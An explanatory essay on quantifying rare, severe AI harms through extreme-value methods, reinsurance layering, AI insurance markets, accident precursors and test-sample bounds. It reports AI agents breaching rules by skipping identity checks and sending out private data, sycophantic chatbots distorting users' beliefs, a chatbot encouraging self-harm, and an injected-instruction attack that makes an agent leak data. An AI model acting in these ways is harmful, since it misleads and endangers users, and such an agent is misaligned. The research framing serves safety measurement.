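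Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, tried to get around the shortage by extrapolating. They wanted to minimise the CVaR for the worst 0.2% of episodes, but a batch of 2,000 simulated episodes contains only four of those. Their method instead fits a generalised Pareto distribution to all costs above a lower threshold u, which it chooses automatically between the 79th and 98th percentiles. That gives it between 40 and about 420 costs to work with. The CVaR is then approximately

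u + β/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

where β and ξ are the fitted scale and shape, and s is the share of costs above u divided by the share in the tail of interest.

Suppose 5% of costs exceed a threshold of 10, and β is 5. Then s is 0.05/0.002, or 25. If ξ is 0.6, the CVaR is about 145, and if ξ is 0.8, it is about 414. With a sample of 100 costs above the threshold, we could hardly tell these two cases apart.

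Even so, extrapolation worked better than averaging the four worst episodes, and its advantage grew as the tails got heavier. In those tests the simulated costs came from a generalised Pareto distribution, which is the ideal case for the method. Extrapolation also did better in a more realistic problem, hedging a financial option, although neither approach settled on the best hedge. The policies had only one adjustable number. The method needs a separate batch of simulations for each adjustable number, so it is impractical for large neural networks.

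Davar and colleagues acknowledge that the most extreme outcomes may lie outside the data. Extrapolation can estimate them only if the data include large costs with the same cause, and A's data include none.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of recent training episodes with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour, instead of estimating the tail. The robot learns to earn more reward while the two are close enough, but ignores reward and learns only to reduce cost once they drift too far apart.

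On PointGoal1, 98.7% of SteinGate's episodes late in training were within the budget of 25, compared with 25.8% for CPO. Its average reward in those episodes was 9.8, about half of CPO's but well above the 3.7 of an extreme-value method that was equally safe. This is more encouraging than Tetteh and Fleming's result on the same task, though SteinGate trained for ten times as many steps. The measures also differ, and a method could keep 98.7% of episodes within budget without being tail-safe. If the 1.3% of episodes over budget each had a cost of 200 and the rest of the worst tenth each had a cost of 20, the worst-10% cost would be about 43.

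SteinGate replaces each episode's cost C with min(C/d, 1), where d is the budget. With a budget of 25, an episode with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 26,000. Chemingui and colleagues do this deliberately, because they regard every overrun as equally catastrophic. The cap makes the method stable enough to work with as few as eight episodes per update, but it discards how severe an overrun is. Eight episodes would also almost never include a one-in-10,000 event.

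In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) added rare bad events to the training data. They replaced the usual costs with a small cost for effort and a fixed extra cost whenever the robot's combined sensor readings exceeded a threshold. The robots could therefore learn about these cost spikes, but all the spikes in a given task were the same size, which the researchers had chosen.

They trained each of seven methods five times on each of five tasks, for 175 runs in all. In 18 of those runs, the final policy met the budget on average but exceeded it in the worst 5% of episodes. They tested each policy on only 20 episodes, so the "worst 5%" was a single episode.

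Part of their own method, BCPPO, doesn't need a catastrophe in the data. It trains five predictors of future cost and penalises actions on which they disagree. In a separate test, the researchers removed part of the training data and retrained the predictors, which then disagreed more in the missing region. Disagreement can therefore indicate that the robot is in an unfamiliar situation, even if nothing bad has happened there yet.

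It is only a warning, and Hou and colleagues say it provides no safety guarantee. The predictors can all be wrong in the same way. The penalty also works only when λ, the weight that enforces the average budget, is above zero, because the method multiplies the penalty by λ. On one of the locomotion tasks, λ was above zero in 0.1% of the recorded updates, so the robot learned almost entirely from reward.

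## How do reinsurers divide small losses from catastrophic ones?

CVaR, like the average, summarizes a harm profile as a single number. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, instead divide losses into ranges by size and price each range separately. As Patrik explains in *Reinsurance* (2001), an insurer usually keeps its smaller, predictable claims and shares the larger, infrequent ones with reinsurers. The part it keeps is called its retention.

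### Forms of reinsurance

In a quota share, the simplest form of reinsurance, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of the premiums and pays the same percentage of every loss. If an insurer covered systems A, B and C and bought a 50% quota share, the reinsurer would expect to pay 10,000 units a year for each system. The contract reduces the insurer's small and large losses by the same percentage, so it gives nobody a reason to treat the three systems differently.

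In an excess-of-loss contract, the reinsurer pays only the part of a loss above the retention, up to a limit. The contract has to define what counts as one loss. Per-risk cover treats the claims from one event under a single policy as one loss, and in property insurance a single policy typically means one building. Per-event cover adds up the claims from one event under all the insurer's policies, so a hurricane that damages 5,000 houses is one loss.

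Stop-loss cover adds up all losses over a period, usually a year, whatever caused them. The reinsurer pays the part of the total above a stated amount. If that amount were 20,000 units, the same as the safety budget, the reinsurer would expect to pay about 9,900 units a year for A, 9,500 for C and 56 for B. These amounts separate B from the other two systems but hardly separate A from C.

| Form | What the reinsurer pays | Part of the harm profile that matters |
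|---|---|---|
| Quota share | A fixed share of every loss | All of it, in proportion |
| Per-risk excess of loss | The part of one policy's loss above the retention | Severity of individual losses |
| Per-event excess of loss | The part of one event's combined losses above the retention | Severity, including many losses with one cause |
| Stop-loss | The part of the year's total above a stated amount | Aggregate loss |

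Insurers usually combine several forms of reinsurance. In Patrik's sample programme for a medium-sized company, the property side includes per-risk cover, in which reinsurers pay up to $200,000 of the loss on each risk above the first $200,000. It also includes four layers of catastrophe cover, in which reinsurers pay 95% of an event's losses between $5 million and $40 million.

### One layer of the harm profile

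Suppose a reinsurer covers 900,000 units above a retention of 100,000 per event. For an event of size X, it pays

min(max(X − 100,000, 0), 900,000)

Minor harms never reach this layer. A's catastrophe of 1,000,000 units uses all of it, while C's severe harm of 200,000 units uses only the first 100,000. The reinsurer's expected payments per year are

A: 0.01 × 900,000 = 9,000

B: 0

C: 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000

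All three systems have the same mean, and A and C also have the same worst-5% CVaR, but each of the three has a different expected loss in this layer.

Clark (1996), in *Basics of Reinsurance Pricing*, gives the general formula. Let E[X; L] be the average loss when every loss larger than L counts as L. For a layer of width w above a retention a, the expected loss per event is then

E[X; a + w] − E[X; a]

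Multiplying by the number of events per year gives the annual figure. On Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, drawn with frequencies, it is the area under the curve between a and a + w. Layers that cover the whole range therefore add up to the ordinary expected harm:

| System | Below 100,000 | 100,000 to 200,000 | 200,000 to 1,000,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
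| B | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| C | 15,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

With a separate limit on each column, halving A's minor harms would make no room for more catastrophes.

Each figure is still an average within its layer. A system that did 200,000 units of harm at a rate of 0.09 a year would also cost the reinsurer 9,000 units a year, and only the split at 200,000 distinguishes it from A. The figures also leave out harm above the top of the layer, so the reinsurer would still pay 900,000 if A's catastrophe did 10 million units of harm.

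Expected losses in a layer can also change much faster than the total. In an example from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023), a $1 million loss grows by 20%, and the part above $900,000 triples from $100,000 to $300,000. If all of C's harms became 20% worse, its expected total would rise by 20%, but its expected loss in the 900,000-unit layer would rise by 40%, from 5,000 to 7,000. A's expected loss in the layer wouldn't change, because its catastrophe already exhausts the layer.

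### Many small claims with one cause

In the earlier example of a shared defect, a faulty update leads to a million claims of 1 unit each. Under per-risk cover above 100,000 units, the reinsurer would pay nothing. Under per-event cover, the claims count as one loss of 1,000,000 units. If such an update happens once a century, the layer's expected cost is 9,000 units a year, the same as for A. Ten thousand unrelated cancellations a year would cost the reinsurer nothing.

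Insurers buy per-event cover because a company that can pay 10,000 scattered claims a year may not survive a million claims in one night. In liability insurance, the highest cover of this kind is called a clash cover. It starts above the limit of every individual policy, so an ordinary claim on one policy can't reach it, though a court award above the policy limit might. Patrik notes that property catastrophe cover usually applies only if an event affects at least two policyholders.

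The insurer and reinsurer still have to agree on which claims belong to the same event. That is fairly easy for a hurricane, which has a name and a date. A flaw in a widely used AI model might cause scattered errors for months before anyone connected them, and the two companies could reasonably disagree about whether the errors were one event or thousands.

### How the evidence changes with height

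Actuaries use experience rating, which starts with the insurer's own claims, for layers that losses reach in most years. Clark prices a layer of $400,000 above $100,000 from 14 losses between 1988 and 1995. Clark raises each loss by 4% a year for inflation, keeps the part that falls within the layer, allows for claims that are still growing, and divides the result by the premiums. The average is 12.4% of premium, although single years range from 0% to 45%.

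For higher layers, experience rating can produce what Clark calls "free cover". Suppose the largest loss on record, after inflation, is $500,000. The method then gives the same price for cover from $250,000 to $500,000 as for cover from $250,000 to $1 million, so the reinsurer charges nothing for the top half-million. Experience rating based on A's incident log would likewise set a price of zero for every layer above 1 unit until the first catastrophe.

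Exposure rating instead starts with what the insurer could lose now, such as the value of the buildings it covers, and applies a severity curve based on losses across the market. On Clark's illustrative curve, 49% of the expected loss on a building lies below 20% of its insured value, and 93% lies below its full insured value. The rest comes from costs such as lost business. For a building insured for $500,000, the layer from $100,000 to $500,000 therefore contains 93% − 49% = 44% of the expected loss.

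Clark prices the free cover by combining experience rating with exposure rating. In the example, experience rating gives 16% of premium for the lower layer and 0% for the upper one, while exposure rating gives 20% and 10%. Clark keeps the 16% for the lower layer because it is based on actual claims. Under exposure rating, the upper layer costs half as much as the lower one, so Clark sets it at 8%.

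The Casualty Actuarial Society (2019) lists exposure rating as a method for new business with too little history or business that has changed so much that its old claims are less relevant. Both descriptions fit AI systems, which developers often replace within months. For an AI agent, the counterpart of a building's value would be what the agent can reach, such as the accounts it can pay from and the databases it can delete. Xu and colleagues used each customer's assets this way to estimate the size of a loss.

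The borrowed severity curve is the weak point. Clark warns that the basic method assumes a $10,000 loss on a $100,000 building is as likely as a $100,000 loss on a $1 million building, which may be badly wrong for large commercial sites. In liability insurance, prices for high layers depend heavily on a single shape parameter, so an error in it matters most for those layers, which have the fewest claims to reveal it.

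Catastrophes need another method. One of Clark's examples is a property portfolio with six years of claims, including one from Hurricane Andrew that added about 15 percentage points to the ratio of losses to premiums. Six years is too short to establish how often such hurricanes strike, so Clark removes Andrew from the record and adds an allowance of 10 points instead. Reinsurers used to price catastrophe cover by payback period. For instance, a premium of $2 million a year for $10 million of cover is based on one total loss every five years. Reinsurers now mostly use computer models that simulate many possible disasters, calculate how strongly each would hit every insured building, estimate the damage, and apply the policy terms.

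Clark describes a "pricing paradox". If a reinsurer has enough data to price a contract precisely, the losses are probably stable enough for the insurer to keep them instead of buying the contract. The layers insurers most want to pass on are therefore the ones with the least certain prices.

Scenarios can also support a limit that applies no matter how unlikely the disaster is. Lloyd's, in *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)*, requires the syndicates that sell insurance in its London market to estimate their losses from specified disasters. It uses the results to stress-test each syndicate and the market as a whole. Under Lloyd's guidelines for 2026, a syndicate with its own capital model must keep its loss from most of these scenarios below 80% of its required capital plus forecast profit, and below 30% after reinsurance.

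The limits cover only disasters that someone has thought to specify. In its systemic risk research, Lloyd's treats scenarios as a way to think about plausible futures, not as predictions.

### AI insurance in late 2026

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. In the June 2026 version, they classified each of the 1,430 combinations from public documents:

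| Public position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer claims to cover the threat | 243 | 17.0% |
| Policy neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 8.9% |
| Insurer excludes it | 91 | 6.4% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | 67.8% |

The first figure is an upper bound because the researchers relied on marketing material, not the contracts that determine whether an insurer pays.

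Researchers found that insurers sort AI risk mainly by type of failure. Insurers claim that eight products cover false statements by a model. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has backed performance guarantees since 2018, mainly to cover models becoming less accurate as conditions change. Another insurer, Coalition, pays for the response to a deepfake.

Exclusions also depend on the type of risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion, which Leung and colleagues judged to apply to 39 of the 55 threats. Such exclusions remove cover for losses of any size. The size of a loss matters mostly because policies have limits, such as $25 million at Armilla and $50 million at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting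 Company (AIUC), two firms that specialise in AI cover.

Leung and colleagues also assess the threats against six conditions for private insurance, which they condense from a 1982 list by Berliner. The contrast is sharpest between a model's false statements and the failure of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that many companies build their products on:

| Condition | False statements by a model | Failure of a shared foundation model |
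|---|---|---|
| Losses are accidental | Met | Met |
| Insurers can estimate probability and severity | Met | Partly met |
| Losses are independent | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss is bounded | Met | Not met |
| The premium is affordable | Met | Not met |
| No intentional acts or reduced care by the insured | Met | Met |

A policy limit caps an insurer's loss from one customer, but not its total loss when many customers rely on the same model. An insurer with 1,000 such customers, each with a $25 million limit, could owe $25 billion after a single failure. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers losses accumulating across many policyholders in this way.

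Hurricanes cause correlated losses too, and reinsurers cover those. But according to Leung and colleagues, a storm is an outside event with a measurable strength, while a model failure has no obvious trigger or scale. That makes it difficult to write a catastrophe bond for model failures, because investors in such a bond lose money only if a specified event occurs. An outage at a model provider might trigger the bond when customers had lost little, and a subtle error that cost them a great deal might not. The researchers expect companies to start with simpler measures, such as using more than one model provider. Later, companies in the same industry might form a pool that pays routine losses and buys reinsurance for larger ones.

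Their argument about correlation is convincing, but their conclusion that the premium would be unaffordable is a judgement. None of the specialised AI products they studied has published the claims history needed to check it. The incident data they cite are also hard to interpret. A companion study of 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026 included none from declining model accuracy, which seven products are sold as covering, but gradual declines may be less likely to make the news. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, and only three products are sold as covering it.

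In October 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, filed to sell shares to the public. It warned in the filing that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026).

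Companies list many unlikely misfortunes in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence about how probable a catastrophe is. But Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is 30 times AIUC's limit. The filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

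### Limits of the insurance analogy

Reinsurance shifts the cost of harm without preventing it. If A's developer paid a reinsurer to cover the whole layer above 100,000 units, A would still cause a catastrophe once a century on average. Even financially, reinsurance can't be expected to make an insurer's bad business good in the long run, according to Patrik. Reinsurance could also make A more dangerous if the developer took less care because somebody else would pay.

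Insurers try to prevent this by attaching conditions to their cover. AIUC, for example, ties its policies to an audit. Leung and colleagues argue that developers should address some risks by changing the design before anyone insures them. Their example is an AI agent that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send messages to outsiders. An attacker can hide instructions in the content and make the agent send the data out, so the developer should remove one of the three abilities.

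A premium also requires a finite expected loss. A contract limit guarantees one, even for the earlier Pareto losses with a tail exponent of 0.8, whose overall mean is infinite:

| Layer | Expected loss per event |
|---|---|
| 100,000 to 1 million | about 29 |
| 1 million to 10 million | about 46 |
| 10 million to 100 million | about 73 |

A reinsurer could price any of these layers, but the infinite part of the expected loss always lies above the highest layer anyone has covered.

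Compensation is a harder problem because money can't make up for every harm. An insurer can fully make up for a cancelled booking, but paying court-awarded damages for a death doesn't undo it. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody would be left to claim. Liability insurers also price only what their customers might legally owe, so a harm for which nobody can sue adds nothing to the premium. A developer who used insurance prices to measure harm would therefore leave out some of the worst outcomes.

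The insurer bears losses above the contract limit. Suppose a hurricane costs the insurer in Patrik's example $100 million before catastrophe cover. The insurer pays the first $5 million, 5% of the next $35 million, and all of the last $60 million, or about $67 million in total. It may also have no cover left for the next hurricane. Clark explains that catastrophe contracts restore a used-up layer only a limited number of times, usually for an extra premium.

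If the insurer can't pay, its policyholders bear the loss unless a government pays, as the United States has agreed to do for part of insured terrorism losses. An AI developer can use layers to estimate each range of harm separately, but it can't transfer a death or an irreversible disaster to a reinsurer. It has to make such harms rarer or decide how much of that risk other people should bear.

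## Do frequent minor harms predict rare severe ones?

A developer who tries to make catastrophes rarer may wait a long time to find out whether it worked. System A averages one catastrophe a century but 10,000 minor harms a year. If the two kinds of harm rose and fell together, the developer could watch the minor ones for early signs of trouble. Safety managers in other industries have relied on this idea for decades. Testing it on AI systems requires data on how severe each harm was, which researchers have only recently begun to collect.

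### Grading an agent's mistakes

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as AI agents, running each task five times to see how much the results varied. In one set of tasks, the agent handled customer service for an airline and could change bookings and issue refunds. A separate language model checked for rule breaches, such as a wrong charge or a missing identity check, and graded each as low, medium or high severity.

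The researchers calculate two scores from these grades. Compliance is the share of tasks without a breach. The harm score covers only tasks with a breach. The researchers weight the worst breach in each of these tasks at 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high), then subtract the average weight from 1. Higher is better on both scores. In insurance terms, compliance reflects frequency and the harm score reflects severity.

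They also combine the two into one safety score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a breach) × (average weight in those tasks)

Suppose one agent commits low-severity breaches in 40% of tasks, and another commits high-severity breaches in 10%:

1 − 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.90

1 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.90

The combined score gives the same result for an agent that often makes small billing errors and one that exposes private data in one of every ten tasks, but their separate scores differ. The first agent scores 0.60 for compliance and 0.75 for harm, while the second scores 0.90 and 0. Rabanser and colleagues credit the combined formula to Kaplan and Garrick, although those two rejected defining risk as probability times consequence.

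Even the separate harm score can mislead, because it averages over all the tasks with a breach. If the second agent began to commit low-severity breaches in another 30% of tasks, its average weight would fall from 1 to about 0.44, and its harm score would improve from 0 to 0.56 even though its behavior had only become worse. A developer can avoid this by reporting how often breaches of each severity occur, as the researchers do in one of their charts.

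Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages an agent's consistency, robustness and predictability. They argue that an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. The same objection applies to their combined safety score, which would give that agent 0.99.

The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and high-severity breaches were rare. But the airline tests used only 26 tasks, so five runs of each make 130 conversations. A severe failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations would have an 88% chance of not appearing in those 130.

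### Mild and severe distortion in conversations with Claude

Real use provides far more data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over about a week in December 2025 for ones that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the potential for each type of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic would count as a mild distortion of beliefs, while confirming a user's delusion about a government plot would count as severe.

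In a summary of the study, Anthropic gives approximate rates for each level. Dividing the mild rate by the severe rate gives the last column:

| Type | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Mild cases per severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | about 130 |
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | about 22 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,000 | about 29 |
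| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,800 | about 22 |

Action distortion is the most common of the three kinds of distortion at the mild level and the rarest at the severe level. A developer who used mild cases to decide what to fix first would mistakenly start with the kind that has the fewest severe cases.

Authority projection means that the user treats Claude as a superior. The researchers don't count it as disempowerment, but they tracked it because it may make disempowerment more likely. Mild cases are about 49 times as common as moderate ones, but severe cases, in which some users call Claude "Master", are more than twice as common as moderate ones. If the rate had dropped by the same factor again from moderate to severe, there would be about one severe case in 400,000 conversations, roughly a hundredth of the actual rate. The severe cases may be a different kind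 of relationship rather than a stronger version of the mild ones.

Sharma and colleagues found potential for severe reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. This figure counts conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, whether or not they did. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. The true share is probably higher, since people who act on bad advice may not return to mention it.

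The grades are approximate. Claude's grade was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

### Severity in public incident reports

Public databases cover a wider range of harms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* introduces a tracker that uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, which is based mostly on news articles. The tracker rates each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten types of harm.

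*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the tracker. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1 and only 10 had a rating of 5. Every incident gets a rating for every type of harm, so a 1 for financial harm may just mean that the incident was about something else. One incident that harmed children, for example, has a 3 for malicious content and a 1 for physical harm. The ratings therefore don't show that there are about 117 minor financial harms for every catastrophic one.

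Environmental harm is the clearest case. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reports only one incident with a direct environmental rating above 1. Yet environmental harm ranks first on both of Giudici and colleagues' main indices, because the indices measure how unevenly ratings are spread over the scale, and nearly all the environmental ratings are the same. The researchers warn that a high value doesn't mean greater severity, but a reader who saw only the ranking could easily think it does.

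People also disagree about severity. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated ten incidents independently. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot checks that an earlier version of the tracker rated severity one or two points differently from a human in about 20% of incidents. Only ten incidents are at the top of the financial scale, so a few errors could greatly change the apparent rate of catastrophes.

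A larger problem is that most harms never reach a database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report. Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking victims are the most likely to be included. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes may do lasting damage without making the news.

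Incident databases built from news reports can badly distort the ratio of minor to severe harms. Suppose AI systems cause 100,000 minor harms and 10 severe ones in a year, and journalists report one in 1,000 of the minor harms and eight of the severe ones. The database would then contain 100 minor harms and 8 severe ones, a ratio of 12.5 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1. If journalists lost interest in minor cases the following year, minor harms would seem to fall even if nothing else had changed.

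One entry can also represent a large number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, both about individual deaths, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Nearly all of those conversations presumably come from three entries that described broader patterns, since six of the others were about individuals and three were about safety tests. The increase from 2024 to 2025 was sixfold in entries but at least 5,000-fold in estimated conversations. Readers can't tell from either figure whether chatbots became more dangerous per conversation, because chatbot use and press interest in chatbots were also changing.

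### The accident triangle

The belief that minor harms predict severe ones is much older than these data. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. Safety managers often draw these figures as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

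The argument behind the triangle is that accidents with the same cause differ in severity mainly because of luck. A worker who slips on an oily floor usually regains their balance, sometimes gets a bruise and occasionally suffers a serious head injury. Cleaning the floor prevents all three. Near misses are also far more common than deaths, so factory managers can learn from them before anyone dies.

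Many managers went further and assumed that a lower injury rate of any kind would mean fewer deaths. The construction magazine ENR calls this a "cherished safety theory". But Heinrich's ratio was for similar accidents, and there is no reason to expect preventing slips to prevent electrocutions. The ratio must also vary, and could be a million minor harms for each catastrophe rather than 29.

### Texas City

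On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. On the Board's recommendation, BP set up and paid for an independent panel, led by the former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine its five American refineries.

The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had emphasised personal safety and significantly reduced injuries, but had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as evidence of acceptable process safety, as Izundu wrote at the time. Personal safety covers accidents such as slips, falls and cuts, while process safety means keeping flammable and toxic materials inside tanks and pipes.

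Frequent minor harms and rare severe ones have largely different causes. At Texas City, workers overfilled a tower while restarting a unit, flammable liquid escaped through a vent, and the vapour exploded. Handrails and protective gloves reduce injuries, but they don't stop a tower from overflowing. Earlier overfilled towers, small leaks and failed alarms would have been more relevant to predicting the explosion than minor injuries, even if nobody had been hurt.

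The explosion shows that injuries can fall while a real risk of disaster remains, and that experienced managers can take the fall in injuries as evidence that a disaster is unlikely. One case can't establish how often low injury rates accompany a high risk of disaster.

### Injury rates and deaths in construction

In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2020), Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues tested whether minor harms predict severe ones, using 17 years of data in a joint project with ten construction companies. The total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the standard American measure of safety performance, is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. The law defines which cases are recordable, mostly those that need more than first aid or keep someone from their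 usual work. TRIR counts a cut that needs four stitches the same as a death, and it leaves out near misses, even those that could have killed someone.

The researchers found no discernible association between this rate and deaths. They also concluded that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random, and that most companies have too few of them to estimate a rate precisely. In one of their examples, a company with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.95 under a Poisson model. A larger company with 24 injuries in 6 million hours has a rate of 0.8 and a range of 0.54 to 1.19. The smaller company's rate is nearly twice as high, but the difference could easily be chance.

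Deaths are much rarer still, which makes the missing association harder to interpret. Suppose a company expects 5 recordable injuries and 0.05 deaths a year, and that deaths rise in exact proportion to injuries. If its injury rate doubled, the chance of a year without a death would fall only from 95% to 90%. Nobody could detect that change in one company's records, even though the two rates are perfectly linked.

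Pooling data from several companies over many years should make a strong link easier to see, but Hallowell and colleagues still found none. The amount of data they pooled is unclear. They report over 3 trillion worker-hours, which would require about 88 million full-time workers in each of the 17 years. Ten construction companies can't have employed that many people, so the real total is surely much smaller.

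Whatever the reason for the missing association, a manager can't rely on a company's injury rate to warn of deaths. Some safety professionals now check for the most dangerous hazards directly. In the American Society of Safety Professionals podcast *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026), Elif Erkal of the Construction Safety Research Alliance discusses assessments of "high-energy" hazards, such as work at height, and of the controls on them. For example, an inspector can check whether a roofer is wearing a harness before anyone falls.

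### When a minor harm is a warning

The triangle and Texas City are compatible if minor harms are informative only when they share a causal path with severe ones. To make this precise, an analyst can sort incidents by cause:

severe harms per year = r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + … + u

Here r₁ is the number of incidents a year from the first cause, and p₁ is the chance that any one of them is severe. The last term, u, is the yearly rate of severe harms from causes that never produce minor ones.

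Suppose A's 10,000 minor harms have two causes. The agent misreads dates 9,900 times a year, which is never more than a nuisance. It also skips a confirmation step about 100 times a year. Usually that only affects a booking, but one time in 10,000 it sets off the catastrophe, so the catastrophe rate is 100 × 0.0001, or 0.01 a year. An update then makes the agent better at reading dates but more likely to skip the confirmation:

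| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harms from misread dates | 9,900 | 4,900 |
| Minor harms from skipped confirmations | 100 | 200 |
| All minor harms | 10,000 | 5,100 |
| Catastrophes per year | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The total almost halves while the catastrophe rate doubles. A developer who counted skipped confirmations separately would notice the problem within a year, because that count normally varies by only about 10 and has risen by 100.

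Even the right count can fail to warn of severe harms if the chance of escalation changes. If the developer gave A access to more bank accounts, a skipped confirmation could do far more damage, but the number of skipped confirmations would stay the same. A low count is also no reason to be less concerned about u.

In the compound Poisson model, minor and severe harms are independent only once both rates are known, and a developer seldom knows them. If an update might have doubled both rates, a rise from 10,000 minor harms to 20,000 is strong evidence that severe harms have also become twice as likely.

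### Evidence of shared causes in AI systems

Rabanser and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a shared path. An airline's agent skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller owns the booking, so no harm results. But an impostor who guessed a reference could exploit the same shortcut, so each skipped check is a warning even when it does no harm.

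*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children. In one from 2025, a weapons detection system at a Baltimore-area high school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The paper describes the model's error as ordinary and attributes the severity to the response, which didn't include a human check before the police arrived. A school with the same procedure should therefore treat any false alarm as a precursor of severe harm, even one that a guard dismisses within seconds.

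The disempowerment study offers some statistical evidence. Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, was the most common mechanism in conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion, and it is also part of the definition of the mild form. Sharma and colleagues grouped these moderate and severe conversations by what happened in them, and in most groups the distortion grew as the conversation went on. That fits a shared path from mild to severe distortion. But the researchers only grouped conversations that had become at least moderately distorted, so the result doesn't show how many mild ones escalate. They also analysed single conversations and couldn't follow a user over months.

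Other evidence from the same project, however, suggests that overall sycophancy may not be a reliable warning sign of disempowerment. According to Anthropic, sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Yet among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The comparison is only suggestive, because who rates conversations, and why, may have changed over the year.

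None of these studies tracks minor and severe harms from the same cause over time, which would be the most direct test. A developer could label each incident with its cause and check whether versions of a system with more minor incidents from one cause later had more severe incidents from that cause. Severe harms are so rare that this would probably require data from many developers.

Some precursors of severe harm would not appear in a count of minor harms. Jiao and colleagues describe a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a companion chatbot. They point out that such a relationship can end in severe harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold, so an evaluator who grades messages one at a time might record no harm. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may also cause no immediate harm, but it would let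 the thieves run the model without the developer's safeguards.

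## How can tests bound harms too rare to observe?

A developer who can't rely on minor harms to warn of severe ones has to look for the severe ones directly. The simplest way is to run the system many times and count the failures. For system A, this works well for minor harms, which happen once in 1,000 tasks, but is almost useless for the catastrophe, which happens once in a billion.

### How many tasks it takes

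Suppose a tester runs n independent tasks, each with the same small probability p of doing harm. The tester will observe about np harms, with a standard deviation of √(np). A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, so estimating the rate to within 10% requires

1.96 × √(np) = 0.1 × np, which gives np ≈ 384

The tester therefore has to observe about 384 harms, however rare they are. At A's rate of minor harms, that takes about 384,000 tasks, or two weeks of use. For the catastrophe, it would take 384 billion tasks, or 38,400 years of use, and about 384 catastrophes would occur during the test.

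A tester who only wants an upper limit on the rate needs far fewer tasks. The chance that n tasks all finish without harm is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

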